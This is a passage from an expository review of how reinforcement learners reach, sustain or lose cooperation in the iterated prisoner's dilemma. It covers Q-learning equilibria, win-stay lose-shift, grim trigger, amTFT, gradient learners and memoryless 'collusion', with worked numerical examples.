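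When b_B is 3, players can still cooperate by using the state as a signal. They cooperate in A and defect in B. This is an equilibrium if γ is above c/b_A, which is 1/4 in both examples. State A occurs exactly when both players cooperated in the previous round, so this policy is equivalent to grim trigger and recovers from mistakes just as badly.

Geng and colleagues also trained Q-learners in this game with b_A = 5, b_B = 2, c = 1 and γ = 0.999. The learners' initial values favored defection in both states, but they consistently learned to cooperate in both. Cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups because each member has less influence on the environment. In the k-player version, players can contribute to a common pot, which is multiplied by r_A or r_B depending on the state and shared equally. Each defector raises the risk of degradation, and recovery requires everyone to cooperate.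 With c = 1, r_A = 2.8, r_B = 1.2 and γ close to 1, unconditional cooperation is stable only in groups of up to four.

### Seeing a partner's reputation some of the time

A player may also meet a different partner in every round, so that no partner has direct experience of it. In another model from Geng and colleagues, cooperating gives a player a good reputation and defecting gives it a bad one. Each new partner sees that reputation with probability q and otherwise assumes it is good. Players refuse to help anyone they know has a bad reputation.

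A player who defects against a good partner saves the cost c now but loses the benefit b in the next round with probability q, the probability that the next partner sees its reputation. Cooperation is therefore stable if γq > c/b, where γ is the discount factor. With b = 4, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, partners need to see reputations about 28% of the time.

This result assumes that players refuse to help bad partners. Under the simple reputation rule, a justified refusal damages a player's reputation just as exploitation does. Geng and colleagues find that eight richer rules, which also depend on the partner's reputation, can sustain cooperation without that assumption. When reputations are almost always visible, each of the eight is stable if γ is above c/b.

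### Building conditional cooperation into complex games

In a video game, no single button means "cooperate" or "defect", so a player must infer from a long series of moves whether its partner is cooperating. In 2017, Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich developed two ways to do this. They wanted a strategy that a designer could commit an agent to, whether or not it forms an equilibrium with a copy of itself.

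Lerer and Peysakhovich called the first method approximate Markov tit-for-tat, or amTFT. It first trains two policies in self-play. The players learn the cooperative policy by maximizing the sum of their rewards, and the defecting policy by each maximizing its own. During a game, the agent starts with the cooperative policy and compares each of its partner's moves with the move that policy would have made. It simulates how the game would continue after each move, and adds any extra reward the partner can expect from its actual move to a running total. When the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the defecting policy for just long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, and then cooperates again.

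In the running example, a defection creates a debt of 1, so one round of punishment is enough, as with win-stay lose-shift.

The researchers tested amTFT in a grid game called Coins. Each player has a color and earns 1 for picking up any coin, but taking a coin of the other player's color costs the other player 2. The table gives average results in points:

| Strategy | Earns against a copy of itself | Change from a defector's payoff when facing a defector | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
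|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |

Grim trigger did no better than always defecting because it treated any difference in its partner's actions as a defection, and two separately trained cooperators may take different routes to the same coin. amTFT could ignore harmless differences because it measured what a move was worth to the partner. A new selfish learner came to cooperate when trained against a fixed amTFT player, but learned to exploit its partner when trained against one that always cooperated.

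This method requires the agent to see its partner's moves and predict their effects. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) removed both requirements in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*. Their agent observes only its own rewards. It cooperates while its average reward is above a threshold and otherwise follows the defecting policy. The threshold lies between what the agent would earn if both players cooperated and what it would earn if it cooperated and its partner defected.

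In the running example those two averages are 3 and −1, so the threshold might be 2. After 12 rounds of mutual cooperation, a partner could defect 4 times before the agent's average fell to 2 and the agent stopped cooperating. After 120 rounds, the partner could defect 40 times. A simple running average therefore reacts more slowly the longer cooperation has lasted. The researchers' practical version compares the total reward so far with the totals from simulated games of the same length.

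Peysakhovich and Lerer prove two long-run guarantees for games in which average rewards don't depend on the starting state. If the partner cooperates, both players earn the full cooperative average. If the partner keeps the agent's average below the threshold, the partner earns no more than it would from mutual defection. There is no such guarantee against a partner willing to lose reward to harm the agent.

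They tested the method in a game where two players fish from opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. Young fish are worth 1, but those left alone swim to the other side and mature, and are then worth 3. The agents kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped most exploitation by defectors.

Rewards are a less reliable sign of whether a partner is cooperating when they depend heavily on chance. In a modified version of the video game Pong, scoring gave a player a reward of 1 and its partner a loss of 2. The researchers then replaced the certain loss with a rare but much larger one that had the same average. In short games, a defector could score repeatedly before the reward-based agent suffered any loss, so the agent kept cooperating and the defector exploited it. The amTFT agent resisted exploitation because it judged each move by its expected effect.

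## Which equilibrium do two learners reach, and do they stay there?

The three strategies that Usui and Ueda identified (always defect, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift) all solve both players' equations in the running example at γ = 0.9. We therefore can't predict how two learners will behave from the equations alone. Their behavior also depends on the values they start with, how fast they learn and how much they explore. If they stop exploring, they can settle permanently on one equilibrium. Otherwise they keep moving between strategies, and at best we can predict how much time they spend with each.

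### Basins of attraction

An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning leads to it. Basins are easiest to work out when the players know each other's strategy exactly and switch to a best reply at the same time. *Limiting dynamics for Q-learning with memory one* (Meylahn and Janssen, 2022) uses computer algebra to map these switches. The sixteen deterministic memory-one strategies form 256 pairs, and each pair leads to one next pair.

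We can draw the map for the running example at γ = 0.9 without exploration. Thirteen of the sixteen strategies lead to always defect, some directly and some through other strategies, as tit-for-tat does through always cooperate. Two lead to win-stay lose-shift: that strategy itself and its exact opposite, which cooperates only after the players have done different things. Only grim trigger leads to grim trigger. The 256 pairs therefore divide as follows:

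| Where the two starting strategies lead | Number of pairs | What the players end up doing |
|---|---|---|
| Both to always defect | 169 | Both always defect |
| Both to win-stay lose-shift | 4 | Both use win-stay lose-shift |
| Both to grim trigger | 1 | Both use grim trigger |
| To two different strategies | 82 | They swap strategies forever |

The players swap strategies because each replies to what the other has just been doing. If one uses win-stay lose-shift and the other always defects, the defector's best reply is win-stay lose-shift and its partner's best reply is to always defect. After both switch, they face the same situation with the roles reversed.

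According to *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2022), win-stay lose-shift can have a basin of at most four pairs in 256, or about 1.6%, under these rules, whatever the payoffs, discount factor and exploration rate. But Q-learners adjust their action values gradually instead of jumping to a best reply, and this greatly changes the basins.

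Barfuss and Meylahn studied gradual learning with Expected SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning. It values the next state by averaging over the actions the learner might take there, including exploratory ones, instead of assuming the best action. To remove chance, they gave each learner the average update for the current pair of strategies. The payoffs were R = 1 and P = 0, with either T = 1.5 and S = −0.2 or T = 1.25 and S = −0.25, and γ was 0.99. At most 40 to 50% of 250 random sets of starting values led to win-stay lose-shift, and only when the learning and exploration rates were both small. When either rate was above 0.1, more than half led to always defect.

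### From defection to cooperation in three steps

A Q-learner that never explores can't correct its estimate of an action it never takes. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Quentin Bertrand and colleagues, proves that certain errors in these estimates can lead two learners to switch from always defecting to cooperating permanently.

Suppose the players have both just defected, neither explores, and defecting has the higher value in every state. They defect again, receive 0 and return to state DD. The value of defecting there shrinks toward 0, which is what permanent mutual defection is worth. The value of cooperating there doesn't change, because neither player tries it. If the value of cooperating started above 0, the value of defecting eventually drops below it, and both players cooperate.

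The players now use lose-shift (Komatsu's Frequent Handshake), which cooperates only after mutual defection. They therefore alternate between mutual cooperation, which earns 3, and mutual defection, which earns 0. The value of defecting after mutual cooperation approaches the value of receiving 0, 3, 0, 3 and so on, which is 2.7/0.19, or about 14.2. The value of cooperating after mutual cooperation has not changed yet. If that value started above 14.2, the value of defecting eventually falls below it, and the players go on cooperating.

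That gives the players the full win-stay lose-shift strategy, since they still prefer to defect after a round in which only one of them defected. From then on they cooperate in every round, and the value of cooperating rises toward 30.

One such path uses a learning rate of 0.1. After mutual defection, the starting values are 5 for cooperating and 10 for defecting. After mutual cooperation, they are 20 and 25.

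| Rounds | What both players do | Value that triggers the next change | How it moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–69 | Defect | Defecting after mutual defection | From 10 to just below 5 |
| 70–77 | Alternate between cooperating and defecting | Defecting after mutual cooperation | From 25 to 19.3, below the 20 for cooperating |
| 78 onwards | Cooperate | None | Cooperating after mutual cooperation rises from 20 toward 30 |

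The main conditions on the starting values are

$$\frac{P}{1-\gamma}<Q(DD,C)<\frac{P+\gamma R}{1-\gamma^2}<Q(CC,C)<\frac{R}{1-\gamma}$$

In the running example, the value of cooperating must start between 0 and about 14.2 after mutual defection, and between about 14.2 and 30 after mutual cooperation. The value of defecting after mutual defection must also start below the value of cooperating after mutual cooperation. Bertrand and colleagues call such values "optimistic" because they exceed what the actions are worth when both players always defect.

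Learning can stop at either of the first two steps, depending on the starting values. If the value of cooperating after mutual defection starts below 0, the players defect forever. If that value starts high enough but the value of cooperating after mutual cooperation starts at 10, they alternate forever between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, averaging 1.5 per round. This second strategy, lose-shift, isn't an equilibrium in this game, so if neither player explores, learning can stop at a strategy that solves neither player's equation.

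These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. Bertrand and colleagues suggest first training the learner with completely random actions to get its starting values. In the running example, these values are 20 for defecting and 19 for cooperating in every state. The value of 19 for cooperating after mutual defection is above the limit of 14.2, but with a learning rate of 0.1 the players still reach win-stay lose-shift, after six rounds of defection and ten of alternation.

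### What a shared table leaves out

In this proof, the two players share one table of action values, so they always have the same strategy. Without exploration, they take the same action after CC or DD, so neither defects while its partner cooperates.

The shared-table learners therefore learn the value of both players taking the same action. In the example above, defecting after mutual cooperation has a value of 19.3 when the players stop doing it, and would approach 14.2 if they continued. Defecting alone against a partner that uses win-stay lose-shift is worth 28.3, but the learners never discover this because whenever one defects, the other does too. Kant-Q similarly compares actions by what each is worth if everyone takes it.

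Unlike the Kantian solution, the two copies' final strategy is an equilibrium, because it punishes a one-sided defection. The copies don't learn this punishment. They start out preferring to defect after CD and DC, and they keep that preference because they never visit those states. The proof shows that two copies of one learner can move from defection to a cooperative equilibrium. It is much weaker evidence about two separate learners, because each could discover that defecting alone earns a higher payoff before its partner has learned to respond.

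Exploration makes the copies visit the missing states, and Bertrand and colleagues extend the proof to cover it. Here, ε is the probability of taking the action with the lower value. If ε and the learning rate α are small enough, the players reach either lose-shift or win-stay lose-shift with high probability, in a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. The proof works because the players probably make only a few exploratory moves over a limited stretch of play, and each update changes one value by at most 50α in the running example. A few small changes can't reverse the order of two values that start far enough apart. The theorem doesn't show that the players keep the strategy they reach.

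In simulations with γ = 0.6, the researchers ran each combination of learning and exploration rates 100 times for 2,000 rounds. Smaller rates made cooperation more likely. At ε = 0.2, win-stay lose-shift no longer solved the equations, and the players didn't learn to cooperate.

They also replaced the table with a small neural network. The network first trained for 500 iterations against a partner that acted at random, and learned to defect in every state. It then played against itself while ε fell from 1/2 to 0.01. Over several runs, it first began to cooperate after one-sided defections, then after mutual defection, and then after mutual cooperation. Around iteration 6,000 it went back to defecting after one-sided defections, so its strategy became win-stay lose-shift. The theorem would suggest this result, though the network reached it by a different route from the one in the proof.

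### How noise helps learners leave defection

Bertrand and colleagues describe self-play as the major limitation of their analysis. Barfuss and Meylahn gave each player its own table, so their results are a better guide to separate learners. When they put chance back into the learning process, the share of runs that ended in win-stay lose-shift rose to over 80%, from at most 40–50%.

They controlled the amount of chance by changing the batch size, the number of rounds a learner records before it updates its values. A learner that updates after every round reacts to whatever its partner happened to do in that round, while averaging over a large batch brings each update close to the average update. An infinite batch would remove chance completely.

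With finite batches and 1,000 random sets of starting values, the share of pairs using always defect or grim trigger rose and then fell, while the share using win-stay lose-shift kept rising. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that noise dislodges pairs from win-stay lose-shift less often than from the other two strategies. If so, a basin calculated without noise predicts where learners go first, but not where they will be much later.

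The noisier learners, which updated after every round, needed on the order of a million rounds to reach a high level of cooperation, while those using batches needed about a hundred thousand. Someone designing a cooperative learner would have to weigh the final level of cooperation against the time it takes to reach it.

Geng and colleagues also found that separate Q-learners could move away from defection. Their learners started with Q-values that favored defection in every state, but over 100 runs the typical learner moved from always defect to win-stay lose-shift. The learners used batches of 64 rounds, with b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.999, and their exploration rate fell from 1 to 0.01.

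They calculated escape rates for a simpler game, the one-round stag hunt, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Two learners sharing a table leave each equilibrium at roughly these rates when exploration is rare and B, the batch size, is large:

$$\text{defection to cooperation}\approx\exp\!\left[-\frac{B\,(P-S)^2}{\alpha\,(R-S)^2}\right]$$

$$\text{cooperation to defection}\approx\exp\!\left[-\frac{B\,(R-T)^2}{\alpha\,(T-P)^2}\right]$$

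The numerator of each fraction contains the advantage of the current action, which noise has to overcome. The denominator contains the difference between the rewards that the other action can bring, which makes that action's estimated value fluctuate. In the simulated game, R = 4, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, so the exponent is B/(16α) for leaving defection and 4B/α for leaving cooperation, which is 64 times as large. Noise can therefore move the learners out of either equilibrium, but far more easily out of defection.

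These formulas don't apply directly to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has four states and separate tables, but they show why smaller batches speed up the escape, since B multiplies the whole exponent.

### When exploration never stops

Many studies reduce exploration over time until the learners behave almost deterministically. Meylahn and Schäfer kept both the exploration rate and the learning rate constant, because a learner in use may need to keep adapting to new conditions. Two such learners never settle on one pair of strategies, so they measured occupation time, the fraction of rounds in which the players hold a given pair.

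If the learning rate is small enough, the players provably return infinitely often to every pair of strategies in which each is a best reply to some opponent strategy. This is possible because players who explore can, by chance, act for a long stretch as though they were following any pair of strategies, and each may then learn the best reply to what it has seen. Accidental learning can therefore lead two defectors to cooperate or two cooperators to defect.

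Meylahn and Schäfer's proof requires a very small learning rate, below 0.0004 at every discount factor they simulated, whereas their main simulations used rates of at least 0.1. They also conjecture that the occupation times approach fixed values that don't depend on the start. If that is right, the influence of the starting values eventually fades, though this can take a very long time. Some learners with low learning and exploration rates still showed that influence after 200 million rounds.

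Meylahn and Schäfer predict which equilibrium the players will spend more time in by comparing how easily learners leave each one. A learner changes strategy when the order of its two action values reverses in some state. The reversal is most likely where the values are closest, so Meylahn and Schäfer measure an equilibrium's stability by the smallest gap between the two values in any state.

With no exploration, the smallest gap for always defect in the running example is 1, the payoff lost by cooperating with a partner that defects. For win-stay lose-shift it is 3γ − 1, the discounted loss from punishment minus the gain from defecting. Win-stay lose-shift is an equilibrium when γ is above 1/3, but its smallest gap is larger than that of always defect only when γ is above 2/3.

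Exploration raises this critical discount factor. If ε is the chance that a player picks an action at random, the general formula is

$$\gamma_c=\frac{2\,(T+P-R-S)}{(1-\epsilon)\,\big[\,2(R-P)-\epsilon\,(R+T-P-S)\,\big]}$$

In the running example, it gives about 0.85 at ε = 0.1. At γ = 0.9, win-stay lose-shift has the larger gap when ε is below about 0.12. When ε is above about 0.16, always defect has the larger gap at every discount factor, because the partner's punishment and forgiveness are too unreliable.

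The formula leaves out the size of the fluctuations in each equilibrium, which Meylahn and Schäfer acknowledge also matters. They call the boundary a heuristic and tested it on 13,680 combinations of payoffs, discount factors, learning rates and exploration rates. For each combination they ran ten simulations from different starting values, including the exact values for each of the three equilibria.

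The researchers tracked how much time players spent in five pairs of strategies, which were the three equilibria, mutual always cooperate and mutual lose-shift. They used the boundary to predict whether cooperative strategies would take up most of that time, and scored the predictions with the macro F1 score, which counts both kinds of error and gives equal weight to cooperative and uncooperative outcomes. A perfect rule scores 1, and a rule that always makes the same prediction scores at most 0.5. The boundary scored between 0.85 and 0.95.

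The score depends on what counts as cooperation. The boundary did best at predicting whether both players would defect in at least half of all rounds, scoring about 0.95, but scored only 0.6 to 0.7 at predicting whether both would cooperate in at least half. Near the boundary, and where it predicted cooperation, just one player cooperated in many of the rounds, and the two players were exploited about equally often. A learner above the critical discount factor will therefore probably escape constant mutual defection, but may still cooperate less than the formula suggests.

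After adding 1 to each payoff and dividing by 5, the running example has T = 1, R = 0.8, P = 0.2 and S = 0, which are among the payoffs they tested. But they tested γ only up to 0.85, because the occupation times often took too long to settle with more patient learners. Applying the boundary to the running example, where γ = 0.9, is therefore an extrapolation.

### Why grim trigger almost disappears

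Meylahn and Schäfer found that pairs of grim-trigger players were practically absent from their simulations, even though some runs started at exactly the right values for grim trigger. We can see why by calculating its smallest gap in the running example at γ = 0.9:

| Chance of a random action | Always defect | Win-stay lose-shift | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.70 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 1.39 | 0.49 |
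| 0.1 | 1 | 1.11 | 0.19 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.58 | Not an equilibrium |

Grim trigger is weakest after a defection, when both players are supposed to keep defecting. A player who cooperates alone then loses 1, but at ε = 0.1 the partner has a 5% chance of cooperating by accident in the same round. If both cooperate, cooperation resumes, and the player's discounted future payoff rises by about 16. The expected gain is 0.81, which offsets most of the loss. At ε = 0.2 the expected gain exceeds the loss, so the best reply to grim trigger is to keep trying to restart cooperation.

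More patience makes this worse because it raises the value of restarting cooperation. At γ = 0.99, grim trigger stops being an equilibrium once players act at random in just over 1% of rounds. Geng and colleagues likewise find that grim trigger becomes unstable when γ is high and exploration is rare, while win-stay lose-shift remains stable. Barfuss and Meylahn find the same weakness for Expected SARSA, though at somewhat different exploration rates.

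Even while both players keep using grim trigger, they cooperate in only 2.5% of rounds at ε = 0.1, compared with about 82% for two win-stay lose-shift players. One of the grim-trigger players defects through exploration in about 10% of the rounds in which both intend to cooperate, and this ends cooperation. It resumes only when both cooperate by accident, which happens about once in 400 rounds. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore count grim trigger as uncooperative when exploration continues.

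### Learners that follow a gradient

Q-learners switch abruptly when one action value overtakes another. A gradient learner instead repeatedly shifts its probabilities of cooperating a little in the direction that raises its payoff fastest. *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2019) models two players who adjust their probabilities in response to each other. The outcome still depends on where they start. Even though both follow the same learning rule, they can end in mutual cooperation, mutual defection or a stable relationship in which one exploits the other. The exploited player stays because it has already optimized its own strategy.

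Wolfe and Plotkin study gradient learners with reactive strategies. Such a player cooperates with probability p after its partner cooperated and q after its partner defected, so its degree of reciprocity is r = p − q. A short calculation explains why the threshold for reciprocity is c/b, the ratio of cooperation's cost to its benefit. Suppose that over a long game player 1 cooperates in a fraction x₁ of rounds. Its partner, with probabilities p₂ and q₂ and reciprocity r₂, then cooperates in a fraction q₂ + r₂x₁. Player 1's average payoff is therefore

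$$b\,(q_2+r_2x_1)-c\,x_1\;=\;b\,q_2+(b\,r_2-c)\,x_1$$

Player 1 gains by cooperating more when br₂ − c is positive, which means its partner's reciprocity r₂ is above c/b (1/4 in the running example). A gradient learner raises both of its probabilities of cooperating when r₂ is above this threshold and lowers both when r₂ is below it. The formula has no discount factor because Wolfe and Plotkin use long-run averages.

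The threshold makes cooperation between two gradient learners fragile. Two tit-for-tat players have a reciprocity of 1, so both gain by cooperating more. Apart from mistakes, they already cooperate after cooperation, so they learn to forgive more defections, which lowers their reciprocity. When they forgive three defections in four, a strategy called generous tit-for-tat, their reciprocity is 1/4 and neither gains by changing.

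If both players become slightly more forgiving still, their reciprocity falls below 1/4 and each gains by cooperating less. Since they mostly see each other cooperate, they mainly reduce the probability of cooperating after cooperation. That lowers their reciprocity further, which strengthens the incentive to defect.

To test whether a large population could do better, Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 learners with random starting strategies, each adjusting its strategy against the whole population at every step. A cooperator gave up half of what its partner gained, so the threshold was 1/2. When every learner had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended up always defecting. When rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, it approached generous tit-for-tat and earned nearly as much as unconditional cooperators would.

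In both populations, the learners first became unforgiving, because a random population contains too little reciprocity to reward cooperation. Fast learners also lost most of their willingness to return cooperation. Slow learners had barely changed by then, so they became unforgiving later, in a population that mostly defected. Against defectors, a gradient learner reduces its forgiveness much faster than its willingness to return cooperation, so some slow learners reached a strategy close to tit-for-tat.

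Those few reciprocators could then change the direction of learning for everyone else. In a population of only tit-for-tat players and defectors, every player gains by becoming more reciprocal if the share using tit-for-tat is above a threshold, which is one in seven with the running example's payoffs and one in three with the simulation's. Both thresholds come from a theorem in which forgiveness stays at its minimum, so they apply to the start of the recovery, not the whole path to generous tit-for-tat.

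The researchers also changed the learning rates at the point when all players had become unforgiving. A population that had reached that point with varied rates still went on to cooperate after the researchers gave every player the same, sufficiently low rate. Introducing variation at that point also didn't prevent a population that had learned with equal rates from ending in defection. Varied learning rates therefore matter early on, when they preserve reciprocity, because by the time all players are unforgiving the population is already in the basin of attraction of either cooperation or defection.

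Varied rates also helped populations recover from later disturbances. Wolfe and Plotkin disturbed populations that had reached generous tit-for-tat, running 500 simulations with equal rates and 500 with varied rates. Every learner returned to reliably answering cooperation with cooperation in all the simulations with varied rates, while none did in those with equal rates.

Adding a little noise to the updates also brought a population with equal learning rates close to generous tit-for-tat, but two noisy gradient learners on their own still ended in defection. Without noise, populations of 1,000 nearly always reached the same outcome for a given benefit-to-cost ratio and spread of learning rates, while populations of ten often gave mixed results. The number of partners seems to matter here in a way it didn't for Q-learners, which reached win-stay lose-shift in pairs. The two cooperative strategies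 also give players different incentives. A win-stay lose-shift player strictly loses by defecting if γ is high enough, whereas the partner of a generous tit-for-tat player earns the same whatever it does.

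## Can learners cooperate when defecting would pay each of them more?

Two learners can cooperate for millions of rounds even though each would earn more by defecting against its partner's current policy. This happens when their estimates of the payoff from defecting are wrong, and further experience corrects the error very slowly or keeps recreating it. Two win-stay lose-shift players, by contrast, cooperate because a defector would lose more than it gained. Both cases produce much the same long record of mutual cooperation.

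### A test for equilibrium cooperation

To tell the two cases apart, we can freeze both players' policies and find each player's best reply to the other, which is a single-agent problem. If either player could earn more with a different policy, their cooperation isn't an equilibrium. We can then force one player to defect once, let both return to their frozen policies, and see how the partner responds.

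In the running example at γ = 0.9, two players who keep cooperating earn 30 each. The test gives these results for three pairs of identical policies:

| Frozen policy | Partner's response to one forced defection | Defector's payoff | Is the policy a best reply to itself from every state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-stay lose-shift | Defects once, then cooperates | 28.3 | Yes |
| Tit-for-tat | Retaliates, and the players then take turns defecting | 16.3 | No, because forgiving earns more than retaliating |
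| Always cooperate | None | 31 | No, because always defecting earns 40 |

Tit-for-tat shows why a forced defection alone isn't enough. The partner's retaliation makes defecting unprofitable, but the threat to retaliate isn't credible because the partner would do better to forgive.

The best-reply calculation also helps predict whether learners will keep a policy. Geng and colleagues prove that if every action in a pair of policies is strictly better than the alternative, the corresponding action values are stable under Q-learning with a small learning rate. A small error in one player's action values doesn't change which action that player prefers, so its partner still faces the same problem, and both players' estimates return to their correct values. The theorem doesn't cover errors large enough to change a preference.

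### How learners without memory come to cooperate

Mutual defection is the only equilibrium for two learners who can't observe past actions, but they can still cooperate most of the time. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, attribute this to a link between the two players' estimates, which they call spontaneous coupling.

Suppose each learner in the running example acts at random in 10% of rounds, so it takes its preferred action 95% of the time. It has only two estimates, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Both are close to 28, but the estimate for cooperating is slightly higher.

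As long as both learners prefer to cooperate, cooperating earns 2.8 per round on average, which is worth 28 in the long run. Defecting would earn 1 more, so each learner's estimate of its value rises toward 29. The estimate rises slowly because each learner defects in only 5% of rounds.

Eventually one learner's estimate for defecting rises above its estimate for cooperating, and it starts to defect. Its partner now loses about 1 whenever it cooperates, so it soon defects as well. Both then earn only about 0.2 per round. They update the estimate for defecting in 95% of rounds, so it falls quickly. They rarely cooperate, so the estimate for cooperating hardly changes and still reflects the time when the partner cooperated. The estimate for defecting soon falls below it, and both learners return to cooperating.

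The learners explore independently, but when one switches between cooperating and defecting, the other's rewards change, so they tend to switch at nearly the same time. Almost all their experience of cooperating therefore comes from rounds when both cooperate. Their experience of defecting includes bursts of mutual defection, which lower their estimate of defecting's value.

Geng and colleagues calculate the point around which two such learners fluctuate. In this example, both estimates are about 27.96. At that point, mutual defection lowers the relative value of defecting about 49 times as fast as mutual cooperation raises it. The learners therefore prefer cooperation about 98% of the time.

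This point exists only if exploration is rare enough. If ε is the probability of choosing an action uniformly at random, c is the cost of cooperating and b is the benefit to the partner, the condition is

$$b\,(1-\epsilon)^2>c,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \epsilon<1-\sqrt{c/b}$$

In the running example, cooperation can be stable only if the exploration rate ε is below 0.5. Above that threshold, only mutual defection is stable. More exploration reduces both factors of 1 − ε. One factor is how much more often a partner cooperates when it prefers cooperation than when it prefers defection. The other is how much more often a learner updates its preferred action than the alternative.

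Banchio and Mantegazza derived an equivalent condition for a game in which two players each have $2 and can invest it in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. A player who invests loses $(2 − g) overall and gives the other player $g, so the threshold is 1 − √((2 − g)/g). In their simulations, with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, Q-learners settled on defection when g was low, but when g was high they mostly cooperated, with irregular spells of defection.

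Both derivations assume very small learning steps and identical starting values for both players. Banchio and Mantegazza find that when the starting values differ, learning can be chaotic but stays around a similar point. Geng and colleagues find that, with rare exploration, two learners who initially prefer to defect will still reach the cooperative point if their starting value for cooperation is higher than the value of permanent mutual defection, which is 0 here.

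The coupling depends on each learner updating one action far more often than the other. Suppose instead that a learner updated both estimates after every round, using what each action would have earned against its partner's actual move. Defecting would always earn exactly 1 more than cooperating, so the learner would soon prefer it. Banchio and Mantegazza prove more generally that learners that update all their estimates at the same speed avoid the cycles and don't settle on an action that another action always beats. The operator of an online market could therefore discourage this kind of cooperation by giving bidders enough information about what other bids would have earned.

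### When learning looks like punishment

The test freezes both policies because a partner that is still learning can seem to punish a defection even if it has no memory of past actions. Suppose two memoryless Q-learners each value cooperating at 28 and defecting at 27.8. The learning rate is 0.1, γ is 0.9, and neither explores for the next few rounds. We force player 1 to defect once and let both continue learning:

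| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's values afterwards (cooperate / defect) | Player 2's values afterwards (cooperate / defect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects (forced) | Cooperates | 28.00 / 27.94 | 27.62 / 27.80 |
| 2 | Cooperates | Defects | 27.62 / 27.94 | 27.62 / 27.92 |
| 3 | Defects | Defects | 27.62 / 27.66 | 27.62 / 27.64 |
| 4 | Defects | Defects | 27.62 / 27.38 | 27.62 / 27.37 |
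| 5 onwards | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperation stays ahead | Cooperation stays ahead |

Player 2 lowered its estimate for cooperating after a bad result, and then lowered its estimate for defecting after two more. This looks like retaliation by player 2 and then, after two rounds of mutual defection, like forgiveness by both players.

Player 1 even ends up worse off for defecting, since the whole sequence yields about 22.8 instead of 30. But that loss arises because player 2's policy changes as it learns. If both policies had been frozen, player 2 would have kept cooperating and player 1 would have gained from defecting.

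### How long can mistaken cooperation last?

Cooperation can last forever if the learners stop exploring. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) proves this for a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma and price competition. If two learners estimate that cooperating is worth 30 and defecting is worth less, neither will ever defect, so neither will discover that defecting while the other cooperates is worth 31.

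Xu and Zhao show that if learners keep exploring at a fixed rate, the long-run share of time they spend in mutual defection approaches 100% as that rate approaches zero. Cooperation can break down through a series of exploratory moves by one player at a time, but learners can leave mutual defection only if both explore at once.

In the running example, two learners that have settled on defecting value defecting at 0 and cooperating at −1. If one cooperates alone, it gets −1, so its estimate for cooperating doesn't change. That estimate can rise only if both cooperate in the same round. When exploration is rare, this happens far less often than one learner cooperating alone.

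This result is compatible with Geng and colleagues' finding that memoryless learners near the cooperative point cooperate almost all the time when exploration is rare, because the two results concern different limits. Geng and colleagues make the learning rate so small that chance no longer matters, and the learners then cannot move away from the cooperative point. Xu and Zhao keep the learning rate fixed and wait long enough for even very unlikely sequences of moves to occur.

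That wait can be extremely long. In Xu and Zhao's simulations, the time needed to reach the equilibrium grew faster than exponentially as the discount factor rose. They attribute this to exploration. Each Q-learning update moves an action's estimated value toward a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action. If the best action has a value of 28, even the worst reward in the running example gives a target of −1 + 0.9 × 28 = 24.2. Trying a poor action can therefore raise its estimate, which undoes earlier progress toward the equilibrium.

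Xu and Zhao model this as a random walk that ends when the learners reach the equilibrium. When both players explore in the ordinary way, the average step is nearly always away from the equilibrium, and the expected time to reach it grows exponentially with the distance. When Xu and Zhao prevented at least one player from exploring unprofitable actions, the average step was toward the equilibrium and the learners reached it in a manageable time. Exploring more can therefore prolong mistaken cooperation if the extra exploration mostly inflates the value of bad actions.

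How learners explore can also change the outcome. *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma* (Dolgopolov, 2024) derives a formula for whether memoryless learners learn to cooperate or defect, based on the learning rate and the payoffs, in the limit as they stop experimenting. According to Xu and Zhao, Dolgopolov finds that mutual cooperation can persist in this limit under Boltzmann exploration, in which learners try an action less often the lower they estimate its value. Cooperating learners who greatly undervalue defection therefore almost never try it.

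### Temporary cooperation and endless cycles

Boltzmann exploration makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(Q/T), where Q is the action's estimated value and T is the temperature. A lower temperature means less exploration. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, 2025) examines two memoryless learners that explore this way, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a learning rate of 0.01 and a temperature of 1.

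In one run with γ = 0.8, the players began by cooperating with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. They soon cooperated almost all the time and continued to do so for about two million rounds. Cooperation then collapsed, with one player defecting nearly all the time for a while. After that, both players' probabilities of cooperating rose and fell in a cycle that never ended. In another run, starting from probabilities of 0.5 and 0.48, the cycle began after about 70,000 rounds.

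A rough calculation shows how cooperation can last so long. While both players cooperate, cooperating is worth 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. If each player estimates the value of defecting at only 3, then at a temperature of 1 each defects about once in 160,000 rounds. Defecting is really worth 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17, but each defection raises the estimate by only 0.14. At that pace, the estimate would take more than a million rounds to reach the value of cooperating.

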